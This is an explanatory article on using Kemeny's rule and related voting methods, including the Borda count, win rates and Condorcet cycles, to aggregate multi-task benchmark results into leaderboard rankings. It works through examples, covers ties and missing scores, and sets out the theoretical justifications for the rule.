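# Kemeny rank aggregation for benchmark leaderboards

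## What problem does rank aggregation solve on a leaderboard?

Kemeny's rule combines several rankings of the same items into the single ranking that disagrees least with them, counting one disagreement each time a pair of items is in the opposite order in one of the original rankings. The rule comes from the study of voting, where the items are candidates and the rankings are ballots. On a machine-learning leaderboard, the items are models, and each benchmark task gives one ranking of them.

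Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, describe a benchmark as a combination of datasets, metrics and a way to aggregate the results. They argue that researchers in natural language processing have worked hard on the datasets and metrics but given little thought to the aggregation. A multi-task benchmark tests every model on every task, so its raw result is a table with one row per model and one column per task. The aggregation rule turns that table into a single ranking of the models. Most benchmarks average each row and sort the models by the result. Examples include GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, still call the arithmetic mean the default among prominent suites.

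### Why averages can mislead

Averaging scores across tasks makes sense when a point on one task is worth about as much as a point on another. On many benchmarks, this is far from true. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, compares vision models on tasks that use four metrics whose scores can't sensibly be added. mIoU measures the overlap between predicted and true image regions and lies between 0 and 1. PSNR measures the quality of a reconstructed image in decibels and is usually in the tens. LPIPS and RMSE measure error, so lower is better.

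Colombo and colleagues give a toy example of what happens if someone does. Three systems, here called X, Y and Z, run on six tasks where lower scores are better. Each system's rank on a task is in brackets.

| Task | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 (3) | 0.1 (2) | 0.0 (1) |
| Task 2 | 5 (3) | 4 (2) | 3 (1) |
| Task 3 | 10 (1) | 13 (2) | 15 (3) |
| Task 4 | 0.02 (2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (3) |
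| Task 5 | 1.0 (1) | 2.2 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| Task 6 | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 | 12 | 11 |

By total score, X comes first and Z last, almost entirely because of Task 3, whose scores happen to range from 10 to 15. Without Task 3, the totals are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, and the order reverses. Task 4 has almost no effect on the order, since its scores differ by at most 0.02. The sum of ranks, which weights every task equally, also puts Z first and X last.

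Real leaderboards usually show a milder version of this. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, ranks eleven language models by their mean score on five tasks with very long inputs. All five metrics lie between 0 and 1, so they look comparable. The scores that the models actually get are spread quite differently from task to task:

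| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Range over the eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD (question answering) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| RULER HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| ∞Bench En.MC (multiple choice on novels) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| ∞Bench En.Sum (summaries of novels) | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.110 to 0.176 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (finding repeated requests) | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.099 to 0.256 |
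| Mean | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.392 to 0.588 |

Llama 4 Maverick wins three of the five tasks but has the lower mean. The mean isn't obviously wrong here, because two of Maverick's wins are by 0.001 and 0.007 on 100 test items each, and differences that small could easily be noise. In this table, the two question-answering tasks have far more influence on the mean than the summarisation task because their scores are more spread out. CRFM didn't choose these weights, which are a by-product of how each metric works.

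The natural fix is to put every task on a common scale before averaging. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, gives the best model on each task a score of 1, the worst a score of 0, and places the rest proportionally in between. On the toy table, the averages are then 0.42 for X, 0.51 for Y and 0.53 for Z, which matches the order from the rank sums. But each task's scale now depends on the best and worst scores among the models included. Suppose a fourth system matches Y's scores on four tasks and scores a very poor 10 on Tasks 1 and 6. X, Y and Z all then score close to 1 on those two tasks, so their differences there barely affect the averages. The averages become 0.74 for X, 0.65 for Y and 0.53 for Z, so adding one weak system reverses the order of the other three.

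Some rescalings behave better. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, divides each model's error by that of a simple baseline, clips extreme values and takes a geometric mean. As long as no values are clipped, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. Colombo and colleagues object more fundamentally that no rescaling captures how hard a task is. A five-point gain may take a year of research on one task and only a better prompt on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024) similarly argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that averaging gives the most reward for improving on tasks where improvement is easiest.

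One solution is to keep only the order of the models on each task and discard the scores. Rescaling a metric or taking its logarithm doesn't change that order, so the scale problem disappears. Zhang and Hardt call a benchmark that aggregates scores *cardinal* and one that aggregates orders *ordinal*. The drawback of an ordinal benchmark is that a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.3. How much this matters probably depends on the benchmark. If the tasks all report accuracy on questions of similar difficulty, the gaps are informative and discarding them seems wasteful, but they contain little useful information when the metrics are as mixed as in *Quo Vadis*.

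### Tasks as voters

When each task supplies only an order of the models, combining the tasks is the same problem as an election in which the models are the candidates and the tasks are voters who each rank every candidate. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, have worked on this problem for over two centuries, and their vocabulary applies here. A *task ranking* is the order of the models by their score on one task. A *profile* is the full collection of task rankings. An ordinal aggregation rule takes a profile and returns one order.

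Zhang and Hardt built a small profile that shows most of what can go wrong. Here it is with the models renamed A, B and C:

| Tasks | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | B | C |
| 5 to 7 | B | C | A |
| 8 and 9 | C | A | B |

For simplicity, we assume no task has ties. When real scores tie, a benchmark needs a convention, such as breaking ties by a fixed rule or splitting the credit.

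The oldest way to combine these ballots is the *Borda count*, which ranks models by the sum or average of their ranks across tasks, lowest first. A is first on four tasks, last on three and second on two, so its total is 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 17. B gets 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 17, and C gets 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 20. A and B tie for first, and C comes last.

Borda counts are in everyday use. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses them to rank text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and similar uses, by treating each task as a voter. On its multilingual benchmark of 132 tasks, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth and multilingual-e5-small seventh, even though multilingual-mpnet-base has the lower average score (52.0 versus 55.5).

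The *mean win rate* sounds like a different idea. It is the share of comparisons with other models, over all tasks, that a model wins. In the example each model faces two opponents on nine tasks, which makes 18 comparisons. A wins 10 of them, B wins 10 and C wins 7. (Zhang and Hardt print the rates as 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, because their formula also counts a model as its own opponent. This changes the numbers and leaves the order alone.)

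A and B are tied again because the mean win rate and the Borda count always give the same order when no task has ties. With *n* models, a model with rank *r* on a task beats the *n* − *r* models below it. Its total wins across all tasks therefore equal *n* times the number of tasks, minus its rank sum, which gives 27 − 17 = 10 for A and 27 − 20 = 7 for C. A model with more wins thus always has a lower rank sum.

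HELM, the family of Stanford leaderboards that includes the long-context one, first used the mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics. In 2025 the HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores. According to Gordienko and Schollmeyer, this was because a win rate depends on which other models are compared and can shift with small variations in a task's scores. Both criticisms are fair. *fev-bench* also makes the first, though it still reports win rates alongside its geometric mean.

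### Majorities that go in a circle

*Pairwise majority* takes the models two at a time and asks which of them wins on more tasks. Unlike the Borda count, it ignores every other model when it compares a pair. In the nine-task profile the counts are:

| Pair | Tasks won | Majority winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 3 | A | 3 |
| B against C | 7 to 2 | B | 5 |
| C against A | 5 to 4 | C | 1 |

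The *margin* is the number of tasks the majority winner wins minus the number the other model wins. A beats B on tasks 1 to 4, 8 and 9. B beats C on tasks 1 to 7. C beats A on tasks 5 to 9.

A model that beats every other model in this way is the *Condorcet winner* and has a strong claim to the top of the leaderboard. There is no Condorcet winner here, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. A loop like this is a *majority cycle*, and it can appear even when each task ranks the models consistently. With an even number of tasks, pairwise majority can also fail to order two models because they tie. In the toy table above, X and Z split the tasks three each, while Y beats X by four to two and Z beats Y by four to two.

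Cycles do occur in real evaluation data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found one among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on MMLU's formal logic questions, with accuracy, response time and output length as the voters (shorter is better for the last two). GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This setting is rather favourable to cycles, though, because there are only three voters, and larger models tend to be both more accurate and slower, so accuracy and response time tend to rank models in opposite orders. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often cycles arise when the voters are several dozen tasks that all measure accuracy.

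A cycle is a problem for a leaderboard, which has to put one entry first. Each of the six strict orders of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three majorities. The Borda count ties A and B, even though A beats B on twice as many tasks as it loses to B. Kemeny's rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest individual task comparisons.

The profile alone also doesn't determine which model would lead by average score. Suppose the first-, second- and third-ranked models score 72, 71 and 70 on each of tasks 1 to 7, and that on tasks 8 and 9 C scores 90, A scores 50 and B scores 49. These scores fit the profile. Their means are 74.8 for C and 66.4 for both A and B, so C leads by average but is last by Borda count. Whether C deserves to lead depends on whether its 40-point advantage on two tasks reflects something users care about or just a quirk of those two metrics, which can't be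 determined from the scores alone.

### Origins

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described the cycle in 1785, using three voters and three alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda had published the Borda count in 1781. In *Mathematics without Numbers* (*Daedalus*, 1959), the American mathematician John Kemeny proposed measuring how far apart two rankings are and choosing the order with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Machine-learning researchers arrived at these ideas much later. In 2012, Eugster and colleagues treated the comparison of algorithms over many datasets as a search for consensus, and Mersmann and colleagues did the same for optimisation algorithms in 2015. Colombo and colleagues proposed Kemeny's rule for language benchmarks in 2022, but in their experiments they approximated it with the Borda count, which takes less computation. *Evaluating Open-Weight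 Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used Kemeny's rule to pick the best model for extracting data from medical reports, treating each metric or use case as a voter.

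## How does Kemeny's rule turn task rankings into one order?

To compare possible orders, Kemeny's rule first needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are.

### Kendall distance

The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of models that they put in opposite order. The rankings A-B-C-D and C-A-D-B, best model first, disagree about three of the six pairs (A and C, B and C, and B and D), so their distance is 3. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, because each swap changes the order of exactly one pair. In this example, C-A-D-B becomes A-C-D-B, then A-C-B-D, then A-B-C-D.

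As a formula, write *r*(*i*) for the rank of model *i* in a ranking *r*, with 1 for the best. The distance between rankings *r* and *s* is

K(*r*, *s*) = the number of pairs {*i*, *j*} for which (*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)) × (*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)) < 0.

The product is negative exactly when one ranking has *i* ahead and the other has *j* ahead. With *n* models, the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for a ranking and its reverse. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) divide the distance by this maximum to get an error measure that depends less on the number of models. In the example above, this gives 3/6 = 0.5.

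Papers scale and name the distance differently. Colombo and colleagues sum over ordered pairs, counting A-against-C and C-against-A separately, so they get 6 in the example instead of 3. This doubles every total but doesn't change the best order. Zhang and Hardt call the normalised distance "Kendall's τ coefficient", so 0 means the rankings are identical. Most other authors use that name for a correlation equal to 1 minus twice the normalised distance, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs.

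### The order with the smallest total

Suppose a benchmark has *m* tasks with rankings *t*₁ to *t*ₘ. A *Kemeny ranking* is an order *r* that minimises

cost(*r*) = K(*r*, *t*₁) + K(*r*, *t*₂) + … + K(*r*, *t*ₘ).

More than one order can reach the minimum. Three models have only six possible orders, so for the nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt we can check them all:

| Order | Distance to A-B-C (4 tasks) | Distance to B-C-A (3 tasks) | Distance to C-A-B (2 tasks) | Total |
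|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| A-C-B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| C-B-A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

A-B-C wins with 4 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 disagreements. The nine tasks contain 27 pairwise comparisons, so this order agrees with 17 of them. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, state the rule as maximising agreements. That gives the same order, since agreements and disagreements always add up to 27.

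The rule ranks A above B, although the Borda count left them tied. It puts C last, even though C beats A on five of the nine tasks, because any order with C above A contradicts a larger majority. If such an order keeps A above B, it also puts C above B, although B beats C on seven tasks. If it keeps B above C, it also puts B above A, although A beats B on six.

### The pairwise counts are enough

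We can add up the same disagreements pair by pair instead of task by task. If an order puts *a* above *b*, that pair adds N(*b*, *a*) disagreements, where N(*b*, *a*) is the number of tasks that rank *b* above *a*. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) uses this form, in which an order's total is the sum of N(*b*, *a*) over all pairs where the order has *a* above *b*. For A-B-C, three tasks put B above A, two put C above B and five put C above A, which again makes 10.

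Once the pairwise counts are known, Kemeny's rule doesn't need the task rankings. Two tasks that rank the models A-B-C and C-B-A have the same effect as two that rank them B-A-C and C-A-B, because in both cases every pair splits one to one. More generally, adding two tasks with opposite rankings to any benchmark doesn't change the Kemeny ranking, since together they add the same number of pairwise disagreements to every order.

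The Borda count also needs only this table, because a model's total wins are the sum of its row. Kemeny's rule keeps each pair of models separate instead of pooling a model's wins over all its opponents.

### Margins and cycles

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives a third form of the cost, which makes it easier to see why a particular order wins. For each pair, an order can either follow the majority or go against it. If it follows the majority, it contradicts the tasks in the minority. If it goes against the majority, it contradicts the tasks in the majority, whose number is the minority count plus the margin. The minority count is therefore part of the cost either way, and

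cost = (sum of the minority counts of all pairs) + (sum of the margins of the majorities that the order reverses).

The first sum is the same for every order, and in the nine-task example it is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. The margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. A-B-C reverses only the last of these, so its total is 9 + 1 = 10. B-C-A reverses A over B, for a total of 9 + 3 = 12, and C-A-B reverses B over C, for a total of 9 + 5 = 14. The remaining orders each reverse two majorities.

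We can also draw this form as a graph, with a dot for each model and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, labelled with the margin. If the arrows contain no cycle, we can list the models so that every arrow points down the list, and the total disagreement is only the fixed amount. If there are cycles, some arrows have to point up. Kemeny's rule is equivalent to removing every cycle by reversing arrows with the smallest possible total margin. This is the weighted feedback arc set problem, which is why exact Kemeny rankings can be hard to compute.

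A pair that splits evenly has no arrow. In the toy table from Colombo and colleagues, X and Z tie three to three, while Z beats Y and Y beats X, both by four to two. The order Z-Y-X follows both majorities and has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the task rankings, 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Kemeny's rule therefore ranks Z above X even though they tie, because Z beats Y and Y beats X.

With a single cycle of three models, the rule reverses the narrowest majority. It would be natural to guess that it always sacrifices the narrowest ones, but this is false when cycles overlap. Here is a profile with eleven tasks and four models:

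| Number of tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C-D |
| 4 | D-C-A-B |
| 3 | B-C-D-A |

A beats B on eight tasks to three, a margin of 5. B beats C and D, C beats D, and both C and D beat A, each by seven tasks to four, a margin of 3. Every cycle includes A's win over B, so reversing that one result removes them all and adds 5 pairwise disagreements with the task rankings. Keeping it means breaking the A-B-C and A-B-D cycles separately, which adds at least 3 + 3 = 6. The Kemeny ranking is therefore B-C-D-A, with 28 disagreements in total, and the next best orders have 29.

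So A comes last even though its win over B is the clearest in the table. A loses to both C and D, and both of those lose to B. Someone who cares only about A and B would reasonably prefer the direct comparison, but a leaderboard has to rank all four models, and any order with A above B contradicts more of the data.

### Why a Condorcet winner always comes first

Suppose model W beats every other model by pairwise majority, but some order places other models above it. Moving W to the top without reordering the other models changes only its pairs with the models that were above it. Each of these pairs now matches its majority, so the total number of pairwise disagreements with the task rankings falls by the sum of those pairs' margins. The original order therefore wasn't a Kemeny ranking.

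Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with five votes over three models: A-B-C, A-C-B, C-A-B twice, and B-C-A. C beats both A and B by three to two, and the Kemeny ranking is C-A-B. The Borda count ties A and C, each with a rank sum of 9, because A's four-to-one win over B makes up for its loss to C.

The same argument works for neighbours anywhere on the list. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so a Kemeny ranking never puts a model directly above one that beats it on more tasks than it loses. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this. In the eleven-task example, it puts C first and B second, with rank sums of 26 and 27, although B beats C on seven tasks.

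The argument also extends to groups. If every model in a group beats every model outside it, the group comes first, since moving it to the top without otherwise changing the order can only reduce the total disagreement with the task rankings. A cycle among weak models therefore can't affect the order of a group that beats all of them.

### Tied scores

Real scores often tie, especially on small tests, since 100 right-or-wrong questions allow only 101 different accuracies.

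One option is to give tied models the midpoint of the ranks they occupy, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does when it compares language models by their average rank over benchmarks. Two models that tie for second place both get 2.5. In a table of pairwise counts, this corresponds to half a win each.

Another option is to change the distance. Ronald Fagin and colleagues proposed a penalty *p* for ties, and *Partial rankings* (2018) gives the formula. A pair in opposite order adds 1 to the distance, a pair tied in only one of the two rankings adds *p*, and a pair tied in both adds nothing. According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), this is a metric when *p* is between 0.5 and 1, but not when *p* is 0. If *p* were 0, a ranking that ties all the models would be at distance 0 from every other ranking and would count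 as a perfect consensus. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), which ranks agents by how they fare against each other, uses 0.5. The distance that Kemeny introduced with Laurie Snell also uses 0.5, in the scaling of *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018).

If the final leaderboard can't contain ties, the method for scoring ties on individual tasks doesn't affect the Kemeny ranking. A pair of models that ties on a task adds the same penalty *p* to every possible order, whatever the value of *p*. Counting the tie as half a win for each model, or ignoring it, also gives the same ranking, because the margin is still wins minus losses.

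The penalty *p* starts to affect the result when the leaderboard can contain ties. For example, one model might beat another on four tasks, lose on two and tie on three. With *p* = 0.5 and only these two models, ranking the winner first gives a total disagreement of 2 for the lost tasks plus 3 × 0.5 for the ties, or 3.5. Ranking them as tied gives 6 × 0.5 = 3, which is lower. At this value of *p*, a tie gives the lower total for an isolated pair whenever the difference in wins is smaller than the number of tied tasks.

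Breaking ties by a fixed rule can reverse the order of two models. Suppose B beats A on three tasks, A beats B on one, and they tie on five. Alphabetical order gives all five ties to A, which then wins six to three. Flipping a coin for each tie avoids the bias but adds noise. It seems better to leave ties as ties, since Kemeny's rule can handle them.

Some evidence suggests that ties matter little when data are plentiful. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks language models from judges' pairwise verdicts. Removing all ties left its rankings unchanged on three public datasets and caused two swaps among 45 models on an in-house one. However, its ranking method differs from Kemeny's rule, and a benchmark with ten tasks has only ten comparisons for each pair, so one or two ties could easily decide a majority.

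A leaderboard could also treat differences within the noise as ties, so that a win by 0.001 no longer counts. But A may then tie with B, and B with C, while A is clearly better than C, and no ranking with ties can express this. Kemeny's rule can still use such data because it needs only the pairwise counts.

### Missing scores

Many benchmarks are missing scores for some models on some tasks. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, list reasons such as the cost of running a model, private systems and datasets that others can't access. Evaluators usually drop the incomplete models or tasks, or average whatever scores exist.

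In elections, a common convention is to treat unranked candidates as tied for last place. *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem* (2023) does this for a variant of Kemeny's rule, assuming that voters list only their favourites. That assumption makes little sense for benchmarks, where a missing rank usually means nobody ran the model on that task. Escobedo and colleagues instead treat a missing rank as no information.

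The simplest way to handle tasks that scored only some of the models is to count only observed pairs. A task that scored five models contributes only the ten pairs among those five. Lanctot and colleagues define the Kendall distance this way in both of their papers, so a single head-to-head match counts as a task that ranks two models. A pair's margin then depends on how many tasks the two models share, which seems reasonable, since a pair with little evidence should have little influence.

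Escobedo and colleagues object that this gives more power to tasks that rank more models. In an extreme case, one task ranks ten models, with A first and B last, and three other tasks score only A and B and put B ahead. Ranking B above A removes a net two disagreements on that pair, but it adds at least eight with the large task, one for each model in between. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first and B last, even though three of the four tasks that compare them rank B higher.

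Their preferred distance divides each task's disagreements by the number of pairs it ranks, so that every task has the same total weight. This puts B above A here, which seems fairer because the eight extra comparisons all rest on the same two scores, A's and B's on the large task, and so aren't independent evidence. The drawback is that one comparison on a two-model task now counts as much as all 45 comparisons on a ten-model task. The two versions probably give similar results when only a few scores are missing.

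Himmi and colleagues fill the gaps instead. For each task, they consider every complete ranking that is compatible with the observed one. If A ranks above B on a task and C has no score, the compatible rankings are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. C is above A in one of the three and above B in two, so C gets a third of a win against A and two thirds of a win against B. If neither model in a pair has a score, each gets half a win. The method adds up these fractions over all tasks and ranks the models by Borda count.

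If a task scored *k* models, a missing model is equally likely to fall into any of the *k* + 1 positions above, between or below them. It therefore ranks above the model with rank *r* in a fraction *r*/(*k* + 1) of the compatible rankings. On average it beats half of the scored models, so the method treats a missing score as a middling result, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones.

Himmi and colleagues print an example from XTREME, a benchmark of language understanding across many languages, after deleting 18 of 40 scores at random. Of the ten models, M0 to M9, M5 has no scores left. The others rank as follows on the tasks where they still have one:

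| Task | Models with a score, best first | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | M0, M1, M2, M3, M4, M9, M6 | 87.9 to 90.3 |
| Structured prediction | M3, M6, M2, M8, M9 | 74.6 to 76.7 |
| Question answering | M0, M2, M1, M3 | 73.4 to 76.3 |
| Sentence retrieval | M0, M3, M7, M2, M6, M9 | 89.0 to 93.7 |

The treatment of the gaps changes the leaderboard a lot:

| Method | Resulting order |
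|---|---|
| Mean of the available scores | M7, M4, M0, M6, M9, M2 and M3 level, M1, M8, with M5 unscored |
| Compatible rankings, then Borda count | M0, M3, M2, M1, M7, M5, M4, M8, M6, M9 |
| Kemeny's rule on observed pairs | M0, M1, M3, M7, M2, M4, M6, M8, M9, with M5 anywhere |

(Himmi and colleagues leave M6 out of their printed Borda order. The shortcut above reproduces the rest of that order and puts M6 ninth.)

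The mean is clearly the worst of these. It puts M7 first because M7's only score is on sentence retrieval, where scores are high, even though M0 beats M7 on that task. The Borda version puts M0 first, but it also places M5, which has no scores, above four models that do. Kemeny's rule on observed pairs orders the nine scored models without contradicting any majority, and it gives no information about M5, which seems right. Its weakness is that some of those majorities come from a single comparison. For example, M7 is above M2 only because it scored 92.6 against 92.4 on one task.

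Himmi and colleagues also tested their method by deleting scores at random from four benchmarks and comparing each ranking with the one from complete data. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their rankings' correlation with the complete ranking was more than 10 points higher than that of rankings by mean score. This is good evidence against averaging the available scores. It is weaker evidence about real leaderboards, where the gaps aren't random because expensive models have more of them and developers can choose which results to publish. The experiment didn't include Kemeny's rule, but a leaderboard could apply it directly to the fractional wins, since they form an ordinary table of pairwise counts.

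## Why minimise Kendall distance, and what does that assume?

Adding up pairwise disagreements is only one way to measure how well an order fits a profile. Minimising the sum of the distances to the ballots gives what Kemeny called the median ranking, and minimising the sum of the squared distances gives what he called the mean ranking. He left the choice between them open, but the median became known as Kemeny's rule.

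Minimising total distance and minimising total squared distance can give different orders, even on a small benchmark. Suppose three tasks rank the models A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. The order A-B-C is at distance 0 from three tasks and 2 from the other two, for a total of 4, while B-A-C is at distance 1 from all five, for a total of 5. With squared distances the totals are 8 and 5, so B-A-C wins. Squaring favours orders that aren't far from any task ranking, so here it puts B first even though A beats both other models on three of the five tasks.

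The case for the plain sum rests on a theorem about voting rules and on a statistical argument about errors.

### The Young-Levenglick theorem

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with three particular properties. A rule here is anything that takes a profile and returns one order, or several orders if they tie. In benchmark terms, the properties are:

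- *Neutral*: the rule treats all models alike. If we swap the names of two models in every task ranking, their names swap in the result and nothing else changes.
- *Consistent*: take two benchmarks with no tasks in common and apply the rule to each. If the two results share at least one order, then the rule applied to the merged benchmark returns exactly the orders they share.
- *Condorcet*: if model *i* beats model *j* by pairwise majority, no returned order has *j* directly above *i*. If they tie and a returned order has them next to each other, the order with those two swapped is also in the result.

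The Condorcet property applies to the whole order, so it is stronger than requiring a Condorcet winner to come first. Kemeny's rule satisfies it because swapping two neighbours changes the total disagreement by exactly their margin. The rule is neutral because it only counts disagreements. It is consistent because an order with the smallest total on both benchmarks also has the smallest total on the merged one, and any order that does not have the smallest total on one of them has a larger merged total.

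The hard part is showing that no other rule qualifies. Most of that proof is convex geometry, but one short step matters for leaderboards because it shows that a rule with these properties can depend only on the margins. Suppose benchmarks P and Q have the same margins, and benchmark R has the opposite margins. If we merge Q and R, every pair ties, so the Condorcet property makes the rule return every possible order. By consistency, adding Q and R to P then doesn't change P's result. Likewise, adding P and R to Q doesn't change Q's result. Both merged benchmarks consist of P, Q and R, so P and Q must have the same result.

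Colombo and colleagues cite the theorem to justify using Kemeny's rule on language benchmarks, but they misstate two of its conditions. They describe neutrality as not depending on the order of the tasks. That is closer to what Young and Levenglick call anonymity, whereas neutrality is about equal treatment of the candidates, here the models. They also state consistency one pair at a time, so that if two subsets of the tasks both rank one system above another, the full set must do so too. Kemeny's rule doesn't have this property. Here is a counterexample with 13 reading tasks and 7 coding tasks:

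| Task ranking | Reading tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 5 | 0 |
| B-C-A | 4 | 0 |
| C-A-B | 4 | 3 |
| A-C-B | 0 | 4 |
| Kemeny ranking | A-B-C | A-C-B |

On the reading tasks, the majorities form a cycle, and the Kemeny rule ranks A first by reversing C's win over A, which has the smallest margin. A also ranks first on the coding tasks, where it beats C by four to three. But over all 20 tasks, C beats both A and B by 11 to 9, and the Kemeny ranking is C-A-B. The theorem's version of consistency doesn't apply here because the two halves give different complete orders.

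Under Kemeny's rule, a model can lead on reading and on coding and still come second overall, which will look strange to its developer. This can't happen with the Borda count, because a model with the lower rank sum on both halves also has the lower rank sum on the whole. But Young and Levenglick proved that no rule for picking winners can both prevent this and always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. Their result also applies to Duncan Black's proposal to use the Condorcet winner where one exists and the Borda count otherwise.

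### What the three properties take for granted

Neutrality is hard to object to on a public leaderboard. Consistency for complete orders also seems a modest requirement. If the reading tasks and the coding tasks give the same leaderboard, it would be odd for the combined benchmark to give a different one.

If the majorities contain no ties or cycles, the Condorcet property alone determines the order, because only one order agrees with the majority on every neighbouring pair. Consistency and neutrality therefore matter only for benchmarks with ties or cycles.

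It is also the property that someone who prefers the Borda count should question. Young and Levenglick show that a weaker condition is almost enough. They call a rule *quasi-Condorcet* if a model that ties with every other model can move anywhere in an order without affecting whether the rule returns that order. Only three neutral and consistent rules meet this condition: Kemeny's rule, the rule that returns Kemeny's orders reversed, and the rule that always returns every order. If we also require the rule to return the task's ranking when a benchmark has only one task, only Kemeny's rule remains.

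An example with two tasks shows what the condition involves. Suppose one task ranks the models A-B-C and the other B-C-A. A ties with both of the others, and B beats C twice. Kemeny's rule returns A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A as equally good, so A could be first, second or last. The Borda count puts A in the middle, with rank sums of 3 for B, 4 for A and 5 for C. The choice between the two depends largely on which answer seems right. Kemeny's tie reflects the lack of any majority for or against A, but A was also first once and last once, which looks like the record of a middling model and favours the Borda count. For a leaderboard, the Borda answer seems at least as sensible to me as a three-way tie, though this is a matter of judgement.

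The theorem also starts from task rankings, so it can't justify discarding the scores. It assumes equal task weights because the Condorcet property counts every task once.

### The most likely true order

The statistical argument goes back to Condorcet. It assumes that the models have a true order and that each task's ranking is a noisy version of it. A task orders each pair of models correctly with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent. If a task's comparisons contain a cycle, we discard them all and draw again.

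With *N* pairs of models, a task ranking at Kendall distance *d* from the true order has *d* pairs wrong and *N* − *d* right. If *p* is the probability of ordering a pair correctly, the ranking's probability is proportional to *p*^(*N* − *d*) × (1 − *p*)^*d*, which is a constant times φ^*d*, where φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*. This is the *Mallows model*, in which rankings become less likely the further they lie from one central ranking, here the true order. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, note that it is equivalent to the model of pairwise errors.

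The Kemeny ranking follows in three lines, if *r* is a candidate for the true order and the *m* tasks are independent:

Pr(one task ranking *t*, given *r*) = φ^K(*r*, *t*) / *Z*

Pr(all *m* task rankings, given *r*) = φ^cost(*r*) / *Z*^*m*

φ < 1 and *Z* is the same for every *r*, so the probability is largest where cost(*r*) is smallest.

*Z*, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, doesn't depend on *r*, since renaming the models turns any true order into any other. The result also holds for every *p* above one half, so nobody has to estimate how noisy the tasks are. Lanctot and colleagues adopt this reading for AI agents, where the optimal ranking is the one that mispredicts the fewest comparisons in the evaluation data.

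### The most likely best model

*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) points out that the candidate most likely to be the best may not rank first in the most likely order. Condorcet thought that a candidate who beats all the others is the most likely to be the best, but the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of which candidate is best.

We can see this in the benchmark with three A-B-C tasks and two B-C-A tasks. If all six orders are equally likely before we look at the data, their probabilities afterwards are:

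| True order | Disagreements | Probability if *p* = 0.7 | Probability if *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 4 | 61% | 29% |
| B-A-C | 5 | 26% | 24% |
| B-C-A | 6 | 11% | 20% |
| A-C-B | 9 | 0.9% | 11% |
| C-A-B | 10 | 0.4% | 9% |
| C-B-A | 11 | 0.2% | 7% |

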